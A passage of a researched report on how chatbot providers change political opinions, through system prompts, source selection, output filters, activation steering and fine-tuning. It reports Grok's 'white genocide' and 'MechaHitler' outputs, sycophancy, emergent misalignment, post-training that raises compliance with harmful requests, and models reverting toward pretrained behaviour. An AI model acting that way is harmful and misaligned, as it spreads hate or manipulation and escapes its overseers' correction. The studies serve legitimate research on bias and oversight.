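A provider that dislikes its chatbot's opinion on taxes can often change the answers the same day, even without knowing where the opinion came from. It can edit the system prompt, restrict the documents the model receives, block finished answers, or steer the activations while the model writes. None of these methods changes the weights, so the old answers can return whenever the control is missing or fails.

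| Control | What it changes | Rough speed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text before the user's question | Minutes | Low, since one line can affect unrelated answers |
| Choice of sources | The pages the search software passes on | Minutes | High for a named site, low for an opinion |
| Output filter | What the user sees | Hours for a word list, longer for a classifier | High for particular words, low for a slant |
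| Steering | The activations in chosen layers | Hours, given suitable example texts | Varies with the language, topic and strength |

### Editing the system prompt

Adding a line such as "give both sides on tax policy" to the system prompt makes balanced answers more likely for all users at once, and the provider can quickly remove it. OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce ChatGPT's flattery before it restored the older model, and made another prompt change to stop Codex from mentioning goblins.

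*Don't Change My View* (2025) calls the system prompt a practical, low-effort way for a provider to push a model towards an ideology, such as conservative Christian values on abortion. It also cites 2023 work by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues to caution that current techniques may not make a model express that ideology consistently. Grok's record in 2025 supports both points.

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement in IT-Online. The company did not disclose the wording or who wrote it.

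The circulating wording of the prompt comes from Grok's own answers. According to them, the prompt included instructions to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect it even in answers to unrelated questions. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* warns that Grok isn't a reliable source. A model can reproduce a prompt that is in its input, so the account may well be right, but xAI hasn't confirmed it.

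xAI then promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also announced a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems miss, according to Engadget.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In early July, xAI published a new prompt telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Many reports attributed this to the new instruction, but xAI blamed some deprecated ones. It said an update to software upstream of the bot had restored them for 16 hours, according to Engadget.

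To find the lines responsible, xAI ran *ablations*, tests that remove parts of the prompt and check whether the behaviour changes. Its statement, which Willison reproduced, names three instructions:

- Tell it like it is, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct".
- Understand the tone, context and language of the post, and reflect them in the response.
- Reply "just like a human", keep it engaging and don't repeat what the post already said.

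Only one of these instructions mentions politics. The instruction to reflect the tone of a post could make an antisemitic reply more likely when the post is antisemitic, while producing friendly replies to friendly posts. A developer who tested the prompt only on ordinary questions could miss the problem.

Ablation is the right kind of test for this, but xAI's statement gives no figures, so it's unclear how much each line contributed. Outsiders would also have struggled to spot the danger in advance, because at least one of the three lines never appeared in the published prompts. Willison suggested publishing every new prompt automatically, since xAI's manual process was inadequate.

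The company also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That may be true of what triggered the replies, but their content must have come from the model's learned associations or from the posts it was answering, because none of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact (2025) that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, which can be full of conspiracy theories. Deleting the three lines makes such replies less likely but doesn't remove what the model learned.

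### How far the prompts moved Grok's politics

The *New York Times* measured the effect of Grok's prompts by replaying them. Reporters took system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, sent them to Grok through the API, and asked 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives two examples:

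| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | 16 May: can't say "without neutral statistics" | 6 July: evidence suggests the left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
| How many genders are there? | 8 July: "potentially infinite" | 11 July: two, and the earlier view is "subjective fluff" |

By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the *Times* quoted by FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). That means at least 21 answers moved right and roughly 14 moved left. The Decoder reports only that the social answers "still leaned left", omitting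 that they had moved further left.

Musk had publicly promised to fix answers he considered too progressive, so a third of the answers apparently moved in the direction he didn't want. The counts don't show how far each answer moved, and with only 41 questions, some small shifts could be due to chance.

The *Times* also tested a business version of Grok that lacked xAI's editorial instructions. It was much more neutral and gave answers similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts produced much of the slant in the public Grok. The evidence is less clear for 11 July, because xAI released Grok 4 that week. To isolate the prompt's effect, a tester would have to run every version of the prompt on the same model.

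These edits were easy to reverse. On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. But each reversal changed the chatbot's politics for everyone using it on X, and most of them had no reason to check GitHub for a new prompt.

### Asking the model to be neutral

A provider can also instruct a model to be neutral. The short instruction that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested reduced the slant Americans perceived in the answers. This is the best evidence that such an instruction works on commercial models, but it rests on readers' impressions. An answer about a tax increase could seem neutral because it opens with "people disagree about this" and still give three reasons for the increase and one against.

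Instructions about format can matter as much as instructions about politics, as the word limit in the *Post* test showed. If a provider asks the model to be balanced and also to be brief, the second instruction may undo part of the first one's effect.

"Neutral" is also vague. One of Grok's published prompts let it ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok’s horrific behavior*. What the model treats as non-partisan depends on associations it learned in training, which the provider may want to correct. An instruction to give the strongest argument on each side is less ambiguous, and it's easier to check whether the model followed it.

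### Choosing what the model reads

If a chatbot searches the web, the provider can change its answers by changing which pages it uses. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

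That change depended on the model following an instruction. The result is more certain if the search software removes a site before the model receives any text from it. This is fast and exact for one site, but an opinion usually appears on thousands of sites. Blocking a think tank that supports a wealth tax wouldn't block newspapers that repeat its arguments. Grok's prompt of 11 July included a much broader instruction not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. That instruction could affect its answers on almost any subject in the news.

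Choosing sources also has no effect when the model answers without searching. Claude usually searches when asked about the midterms, but it might answer a general question about taxing the wealthy from its weights alone. Even when the model is given one article from each side, it selects which arguments to repeat and how much space to give them.

### Filtering finished answers

An output filter checks an answer after the model has written it, for example with a list of forbidden words or a classifier, and either blocks the answer or has the model write another. A simple text search could have stopped "MechaHitler", but the many other ways of expressing the same hatred would have been harder to catch. In July, xAI ended up temporarily disabling the bot on X.

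Filters are much less suitable for controlling a political lean. A filter that raised false alarms as often as Ceron and colleagues' classifiers did on news articles would block one in seven neutral answers.

Even a perfect classifier would have trouble correcting a lean that shows up only across many answers. Suppose a chatbot argues for higher taxes in 70% of its answers and against them in 30%. Each answer may be reasonable on its own, so a classifier that checks them one at a time gives the provider no reason to block any of them. If the provider blocks every answer that takes a side, users get refusals instead of balanced answers.

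### Building a steering direction

Steering changes the model's internal computation. Researchers collect texts that differ mainly in their politics, run them through the model and record the activations. They average the activations for each side and subtract one average from the other to get a steering direction.

Suppose a part of the network has just two activations, and their averages are (4, 3) for liberal texts and (1, −1) for conservative ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the direction with length 1 is v = (0.6, 0.8). While the model writes, the software replaces the activations a with

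a′ = a + α σ v

where α is the chosen strength and σ is how much the activations normally vary along v. With σ = 0.5 and α = 2, activations of (2, 2) become (2.6, 2.8). Subtracting the same amount pushes the model towards the conservative side. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used this method on Llama 3.1 8B. They started with 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English. They used a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to find the 256 that best separated liberal from conservative texts, then steered those heads. They measured the effect with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, each presented with 11 prompts.

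In English, steering shifted the answers as intended with all 11 prompts. Reversing the steering moved the answers the other way, which would be unlikely if steering merely disrupted the model. The same steering directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, although the researchers had built them from English texts.

The main setting was α = 25, so the software pushed each chosen head by 25 times its normal variation along the direction. This is an enormous change, and outside English it often made the model's answers irrelevant or turned them into refusals. The table shows the average number of unusable answers out of 62 at this strength:

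| Language | Without steering | Towards conservative | Towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

When steered towards liberal answers in Turkish, the model gave no usable answer to more than half of the statements, so the measured shift depends on fewer than 30 answers. A provider that tested steering only in English, or only towards conservative answers in Turkish, would have seen almost no problem. The model only had to choose one of four options, so even the good English results don't show whether it could still write a sound essay about taxes.

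### Steering towards the centre

A provider that wants neutral answers has to choose a steering strength that moves them to the centre and no further. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (*Steering Towards Fairness*, 2025) tried this in English, Urdu and Punjabi on two open models with about 7 billion weights, DeepSeek and Mistral. They built pairs of opposing statements from the Political Compass, trained a classifier on the activations at each of five layers, and used the classifiers' weights as steering directions.

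In English, combining the directions from all five layers reduced measured bias by about 50% on social questions but by less than 5% on economic ones. Using a direction from a single layer reduced it by up to about 30% on economic questions but very little on social ones. Both methods worked best at a strength of 1.0 and became less effective at higher strengths.

In Urdu, Mistral's economic score fell from 2.5 to zero and its social score from 1.23 to 0.5. DeepSeek's economic score went from −1.0 to zero, but its social score went from −1.23 to 0.2, slightly past the centre. The study's main measure of success doesn't show this overshoot, because it subtracts the size of the score after steering from the size before. The result is 1.23 − 0.2 = 1.03, which counts as a large improvement. The measure becomes negative only if the model ends up further from the centre than it started.

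The study measured bias partly by counting keywords. "Redistribute" and "regulation" counted as left-leaning, while "growth" and "innovation" counted as right-leaning. An answer such as "we should not redistribute wealth, and more regulation would be a mistake" would score as entirely left-leaning. An answer with none of the listed words would score as perfectly neutral, whatever its position. Steering could improve this score just by changing the model's vocabulary.

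Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, extended the approach to 32 languages. The same political idea can correspond to different directions in different languages, so they first rotated each language's activations to match the English ones and then applied one shared direction. They also varied the strength of the push by token, from full strength when the model assigns all the probability to one next token to zero when all tokens are equally likely.

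The scores below, apparently for DeepSeek, run from −10 to 10, with negative values meaning left or libertarian:

| Language | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Thai | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 |

In all 32 languages, the score moved 56% to 69% of the way to zero. The result is impressive but hard to explain, because adding one shared direction should usually push every language the same way, yet Portuguese moved right and Zulu moved left by almost the same proportion. The published formulas don't explain this, because they subtract a direction that points from biased to neutral, which would make the bias worse. That may be a misprint, but the result needs independent replication.

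Varying the strength by certainty also has a weakness, because a model is often most certain about tokens with no political content, such as "States" after "United". The largest pushes may therefore come where they are least useful. The researchers acknowledge that a model's confidence in a token may not reflect a firm political position.

Both studies used automated scores and report that the answers stayed fluent, with exceptions such as economic answers in Punjabi. The 2025 study deducted points for very short or long answers, repetitive vocabulary and a lack of grammatical sentences, so a well-written answer with a made-up statistic would get full marks. The untraceable quotations in Tam's steered text suggest that this is a real risk.

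### Overshooting on other questions

A model's average political score can move closer to zero while some of its answers become more slanted. Suppose a model scores −2 on taxes, −0.5 on gun control and +0.5 on trade, where negative means left-leaning. Its average is −0.67. If a prompt or a steering direction adds 1 to every score, the results are −1, +0.5 and +1.5, and the average is +0.33. The average is closer to zero, but the model now leans three times as far right on trade, and it leans as far right on gun control as it previously leaned left.

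Real controls are even less regular, because they also shift some answers more than others. Grok's answers moved in both directions after the same series of edits. A provider could reduce the problem by writing a separate instruction for each topic, but only for topics it has thought of. Answers to questions nobody tested still reflect an unplanned mixture of the old associations and the new control.

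Quick controls are still worth using. When a chatbot starts praising Hitler, waiting for a new training run would be indefensible. Quick controls are also safer to try because they can be reversed, and a provider can compare the same model's answers with and without an instruction. That comparison is much harder to make with training data. A system prompt may be enough if the problem is a format that leaves no room for the other side. It's a weaker remedy for a lean that appears across many topics and wordings, because the instruction has to counteract the lean in every conversation.

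### Whether commercial chatbots use steering

No provider appears to have said that it steers activations to control the political opinions of a chatbot on the market. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public try a steered version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, but only as a demonstration.

Providers have practical reasons to prefer prompts. Employees can read a prompt and discuss its wording, but a steering direction is a list of numbers, so they have to test it to learn its effects. Steering would also be harder for users to detect, because a chatbot can sometimes repeat its system prompt when asked but couldn't quote a steering direction, which isn't part of its text input.

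## Changing the opinion by further training

A provider that wants its chatbot to discuss taxes differently even without a system prompt has to change the model's weights. It can do this without repeating pretraining, by collecting a few thousand example answers, or pairs of better and worse answers, and training the finished model further on them. The new stance and any side effects then stay with the model wherever it runs, and the provider can't remove the side effects by deleting a line from the system prompt.

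### What a few thousand examples change

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight slightly. A cheaper and very common method, *LoRA*, keeps a layer's original weights W fixed and trains a small correction, so that the layer uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 32 columns wide, B and A have about 262,000 numbers between them, or 1.6% as many.

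The correction is small, but the layer applies it to every text it processes. A simplified example shows how this can change answers on topics that weren't in the training examples. Let the log-odds of a conservative answer on taxes be g + t, where g is a general political tendency shared by all topics and t concerns only taxes. Both start at −1. Training on examples about taxes raises the sum, and because g and t contribute equally, every step raises both by the same amount. When the log-odds on taxes have risen from −2 to 2, g has risen by 2. The log-odds of a conservative answer on gun control also depend on g, so they have risen by 2 as well, although no example mentioned guns. The loss doesn't penalize this change because it is computed only on the training examples.

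### From one political topic to another

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this spread and tried to stop it. They used about 6,000 questions on six topics, and each question had a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They fine-tuned four open models (3 to 8 billion weights) on one topic at a time. GPT-4o mini then labeled the models' answers on all six topics as left (−1) or right (+1).

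To find the parts of the network responsible, they compared left-trained and right-trained versions of each model neuron by neuron. A neuron here is a single unit in the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For each topic, they listed the 5% of neurons whose activations differed most between the two versions. They called the neurons on all six lists *general* and the rest *topic-specific*. When they copied the general neurons' activations from a right-trained Llama 3.1 8B into the original model, its answers shifted to the right on all topics. Copying the activations of one topic's specific neurons mostly affected answers on that topic. The two groups behave much like g and t in the example.

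The remedy, InhibitFT, freezes the general neurons during fine-tuning so that training changes only the others. The table shows how far Llama's stance moved on topics it was not fine-tuned on, as a root-mean-square score where lower is better.

| Trained on right-leaning answers about | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
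| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 20% reduction in the spread. That figure seems to be the average absolute drop, from 0.63 to 0.42, which is about a third of the original spread. The method removed nearly half of the spread after training on crime but only 8% after training on science.

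The spread may be smaller in ordinary use. The test prompts included an instruction to write from "a leaning perspective", and the judge could choose only left or right, so a slight change in a nearly balanced answer could count as a switch from one side to the other. The general neurons may also not be specifically political. They make up about 87% of each topic's list, and the selection didn't adjust for how much each neuron normally varies, so some may be on every list only because their activations are large. To rule this out, a control test would need to freeze equally active neurons instead of random ones.

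### Sports teams and other surprises

Training can also change a model's attitudes when the examples aren't political. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in areas unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. In later work, they trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it acted as if it lived in the nineteenth century. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) describes two ways a model can fit such data: it can learn the narrow task, or it can take on a broader trait that would produce the same answers. A model trained on essays defending gun rights could also fit them in either way, because people who write such essays tend to share views on other issues, such as taxes.

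These changes make sense in hindsight but are harder to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes training one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to name teams from coastal US states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South. The datasets had only 98 and 99 examples, all answers to the same question. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative, then asked both to rate their agreement with nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9.

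Further training changed both models in much the same way, with no clear partisan direction. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while the new versions occasionally answered 1. On ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, the original answered 5 and the new versions often answered 0. The new versions also supported both gun rights and abortion more than the original did.

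Some of this is probably noise. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain its answer of 1 for gay marriage, one reply called marriage equality a basic human right and another said the answer should have been 9. The coastal model once explained its support for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry also suggests that the training may have taught the models to start expressing opinions, since every example gave a definite preference where the original model would have denied having one. Training a third copy on equally short answers about favourite colours would help show whether the sports teams matter, since they would be irrelevant if that copy gave similar political answers.

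Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning shifts a model in a characteristic way, whatever the examples are about. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 24 versions of Qwen3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different trait. About half of each version's shift in activations lay along one shared direction, and no two versions moved in opposite directions, even when their traits were opposites. But these versions started from a base model, so the shared direction may partly reflect learning to answer questions, which Terry's model could already do.

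### From English to other languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found that training a chatbot's political opinions in one language can also change them in others, so a provider can't easily adjust them for one country by training in that country's language. They took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning sentences from English-language party manifestos and used DPO to train left-leaning and right-leaning versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 3B. The right-leaning versions were trained to agree with the right-leaning sentences and disagree with the left-leaning ones, so they couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything.

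They then tested the models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on the 239 voting-advice statements that Ceron and colleagues also used in their survey of training data. The models' stances shifted in all five languages, by similar amounts on most issues. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left, apparently because the models had started on the left.

The change was much less complete in open writing. When Weeber and colleagues asked for opinionated summaries on four issues, nearly all versions of the model still wrote left-leaning text, including those trained to lean right, though these leaned left less strongly. The training examples had all asked for agreement or disagreement. A provider that trained and tested its model only in that format could easily overestimate how much the model had changed.

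*Large Means Left* (2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found that, for some parties, the same model's agreement differed widely between German and English. The average gap for the centre-right CDU/CSU was smaller, with 47.2% agreement in German and 43.4% in English. The models also rejected about seven more statements each in English, so part of the gap may come from a general tendency to disagree more in that language. These gaps don't show that training in one language leaves the other unaffected, because a model can start from different positions in the two languages and still move in both.

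All five languages in the manifesto experiment are European and common in training data. Transfer may be weaker between more distant languages. For example, the Llama model that Waight and colleagues trained on Chinese state news still favoured the government when answering in Chinese, even after ordinary post-training in English.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues tried to remove a slant instead of adding one. Besides the prompts that rewarded balance, they used a second set that rewarded only helpfulness, so that the model couldn't succeed just by hedging or by writing propaganda for whichever side the user requests. They trained Qwen3 14B on about 500 prompts of each kind, with these results:

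| Test | Before | After | Best commercial or open model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent rhetoric | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Consistent helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The first two tests are close to what the training rewarded. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in testing, but they gave both the same list of manipulative techniques, so the model may partly have learned to meet the grading criteria. The third result is stronger evidence because Anthropic's prompts are quite different from those in training.

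Training also worked better than prompting. Adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to the prompt made rhetoric more consistent but made helpfulness less consistent by about as much, so the average was almost unchanged.

The training also improved the model's answers to questions it didn't cover. Before training, the model's choices in hypothetical trade-offs implied that it valued the lives of every non-white racial group less than those of white people. Afterwards, the implied values were much closer to equal. This change was welcome, but the training examples didn't target it, which is a reason to test widely even after successful training.

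The method can be biased by the left-leaning and right-leaning answers that Gemini wrote for each topic. If Gemini's left-leaning answer on taxes is mild and its right-leaning answer is extreme, the midpoint is right of centre, and training moves the model towards it. The topics come from American and other Western politics. Each test is also a single exchange, so the results don't show how the model behaves in a long conversation as the user's politics gradually become clear.

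### Predicting a shift before training

Side effects can appear almost anywhere, so developers would like to predict them before training. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed doing this with *persona vectors*, which are steering directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). They calculate each vector from answers that display the trait and answers that suppress it, after using a judge model to remove any that don't do so as intended.

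To predict how a dataset will affect a trait, they calculate its *projection difference*:

ΔP = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the answer the model already gives to that prompt. The function a averages the model's activations over an answer, and v is the persona vector scaled to length 1.

Subtracting the score of the model's own answer matters because training has little effect where the model already does what the example shows. In a made-up case, v represents support for redistribution. On a question about taxes, the training answer scores 3.0 and the model's own answer scores 2.8, a difference of 0.2. On a question about public libraries, the scores are 1.5 and 0.3, a difference of 1.2. Training on the library answer would push the model further towards redistribution, even though the tax answer scores higher.

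Projection differences predicted trait changes well across the datasets tested, with correlations that *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes as strong. In a further test on real chatbot conversations, training on the examples with the highest projection differences produced more of the trait than training on random ones, even after a filter had removed the examples that displayed it openly. This would be useful for detecting political slant, which may not be visible in any single answer. But many of the datasets in the main test were designed to instil bad traits, and the resulting large differences make a high correlation easier to get. The tests also covered character traits rather than political positions.

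A developer who uses persona vectors must know which traits to look for. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* avoids this by grouping changes in a model's behaviour without naming them in advance. It then traces each group to training examples and retrains on altered data to check the result. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) condenses a whole dataset into a pattern of activations and adds it to a model that has not been trained on that dataset while the model answers test questions. If the answers become partisan, training on the dataset would probably have the same effect. To detect drift during training, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures each checkpoint along seven trait directions.

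### Correcting a trait during training or afterwards

If training does instil an unwanted trait, a developer can subtract the persona vector whenever the finished model writes. Chen and colleagues found that this worked but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They preferred *preventative steering*, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If fitting the data requires a shift of 3 along the vector and the software supplies all of it, the weights don't need to change to produce that shift. Removing the vector then leaves the model roughly where it started. In their tests, this method lowered MMLU scores little or not at all.

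Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that exam scores can fail to reveal other damage. They fine-tuned three open models on data that instils sycophancy or hallucination and varied the strength of the preventative steering. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of tests, but the models' willingness to help with harmful requests changed greatly. In the hallucination runs, the share of successful attacks on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Hallucination itself was much harder to reduce and stayed at 70% or above in every model.

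The hallucination training data had probably caused much of the model's vulnerability to attacks, so steering may have reduced successful attacks mostly by undoing that damage. Without steering, attacks on the same model succeeded only 20% of the time after training on the sycophancy data. For sycophancy, the safety tests gave mixed results. On Qwen2.5 14B, one attack test began and ended at 48%, while compliance with unsafe requests in another rose from 42% to 59%.

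Each result comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues tested subtraction only on the original models, not the fine-tuned ones, so they don't compare the two remedies on equal terms. Still, a developer who used either remedy against a political lean would have to check refusals and other behaviour separately, since a stable exam score is little evidence that they haven't changed.

### Whether the old opinion is still there

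Fine-tuning may replace a tendency learned in pretraining or only suppress it. The difference matters to providers because a suppressed opinion, such as one on taxes, could return after an unrelated update.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) supports the case for covering. The researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, though the one for humour barely worked even at the end. Adding the early vectors to the post-trained model still brought out the traits. Post-training made some traits harder to bring out, mainly during preference optimisation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed.

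That conclusion is too strong. The earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining, on a scale where identical directions score 1, so pretraining continued to reshape them. More importantly, a model needs some representation of evil to write a villain or recognise a threat, so the survival of that representation doesn't mean the finished model is inclined to be evil. Similarly, Llama's partisan direction survived post-training even though the range of the model's scores along it narrowed.

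Some experiments test the question more directly by trying to reverse post-training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models are *elastic*, meaning that they tend to return towards what they learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models given the most examples in the first round scored highest at first, but their scores fell fastest in the second round and ended below those of the other models. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

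Their theory attributes this to the sizes of the datasets. It predicts that further training will worsen a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times larger than the post-training data, the model should lose the effects of post-training 1,000 times as fast as those of pretraining. But the proof assumes the model learned all the data together, whereas developers train in stages.

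The loss, −log p, also provides a simpler explanation for a fast initial fall, because its gradient is larger when the model gives an example a lower probability. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the training answer a probability of 0.05, the gradient with respect to the log-odds has a magnitude of 0.95, compared with 0.5 at a probability of 0.5. A model with a lot of positive training gives negative examples a lower probability, so it should change faster at first even if nothing pulls it back towards pretraining. This doesn't explain why those models ended up worse, so elasticity may still play a part.

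In another test, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by the others. Returning to an earlier checkpoint gave a lower loss than moving to a later one in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only very slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721). The result may also be due to the earlier checkpoints' answers being easier to predict.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) nevertheless builds on this idea, treating the examples that conflict most with a model's current behaviour as the most likely to make it return to its old behaviour. A developer could apply this by checking an update's training data for examples that conflict sharply with the stance it wants to keep.

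Other results fit the replacement view better. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, DPO almost completely replaced one model's stance on abortion. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that a steering effect built permanently into the weights was neither fundamentally fragile nor completely robust under further training. Models trained to stop refusing lost more of that change under later fine-tuning than models trained to be brief, which suggests that the content of the new data matters. Old behaviour could also return without the training reversing the original edit to the weights, so its return isn't always explained by the removal of an added layer.

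These experiments suggest that post-training can change a model's usual answers almost completely without removing its ability to give the old ones. It is less certain whether the old answers tend to return on their own, especially for political opinions, which none of the reversal experiments tested. To test this, researchers could train two base models, one leaning left and one leaning right, to take the same stance on taxes. They could then train both on unrelated material, such as recipes or computer code, and see whether each drifts back towards its original leaning. Training on opposing answers, as Ji and colleagues did, can't distinguish a tendency to return to old answers from the effect of the new data.

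### Weights that anyone can retrain

A provider that runs a chatbot on its own servers can test an update for such drift and restore the previous version if it finds any, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. A developer that publishes the weights cannot do this for downloaded copies. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further in any direction, and the developer's system prompt and output filters no longer apply.

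Retraining a small model takes few resources. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion weights on a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Terry's examples would fit on a couple of printed pages, and a commercial service did the training. Weeber and colleagues withheld their left and right models because people could use them for purposes such as political bots on social media. But the manifestos and code are public, so anyone with a similar machine could make equivalent models.

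People also use this freedom to remove a slant. In 2025, the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors, and released the result as R1 1776. Phan and colleagues could make Qwen more even-handed because its developer, Alibaba, had published the weights. Ji and colleagues call open release a double-edged sword because it lets outsiders find and repair faults, but also makes misuse much easier if a model's training becomes easy to reverse.

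A developer that discovers a political slant in a published model can release a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded or make anyone switch to the new one.

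## What providers disclose and what the law asks of them

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on their providers' servers, so outsiders who want to know why one of them supports a wealth tax depend largely on what its provider publishes. Providers often can't fully explain the opinion themselves, but they have unpublished records that would narrow down the causes.

### What a provider doesn't know and what it withholds

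No provider can reliably list the documents that led to a particular opinionated answer. Checking such a list would take retraining experiments that nobody runs on commercial models. Providers can more easily find out which answers their training rewards favour. OpenAI didn't know that one of its rewards favoured answers that mentioned goblins until it compared the scores, and it could make the same comparison for answers about taxes.

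Companies already have some facts in their files. For example, xAI must have been able to read the unauthorised instruction behind Grok's "white genocide" posts, but it has never published the wording.

A full explanation of a chatbot's stance would draw on five records. The table compares what four companies publish about their current chatbots with what the Allen Institute for AI publishes about its open model OLMo 3. "No" means no such publication appears to exist.

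| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Kinds of source | Kinds of source | Kinds of source, by model family | Kinds of source | The text itself |
| Preference data | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reward definitions | Partial accounts after two failures | Some of the traits it rewards | No | No | Yes |
| Checkpoints from each stage | No | No | No | No | Yes |
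| History of the system prompt | No | Yes, for Claude.ai | No | Yes, with gaps | Depends on who runs the model |

The preference data would be especially useful, because an auditor could check whether the preferred answers about taxes tended to favour one side. File size is a poor reason to keep this data private. OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus takes up 4.05 terabytes, according to Ceron and colleagues, while its preference data takes up 810 megabytes, about a five-thousandth as much. A commercial model's preference data is probably larger than OLMo 3's, but it should still be tiny compared with the pretraining corpus.

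Companies publish much less about this stage. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 mentions data from labelling services and paid contractors. From this, a reader can learn who produced some of the data, but not which answers the contractors preferred or what instructions they had.

Open records make experiments possible but don't replace them, and the survey of OLMo's data still produced only correlations.

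### What the European summaries contain

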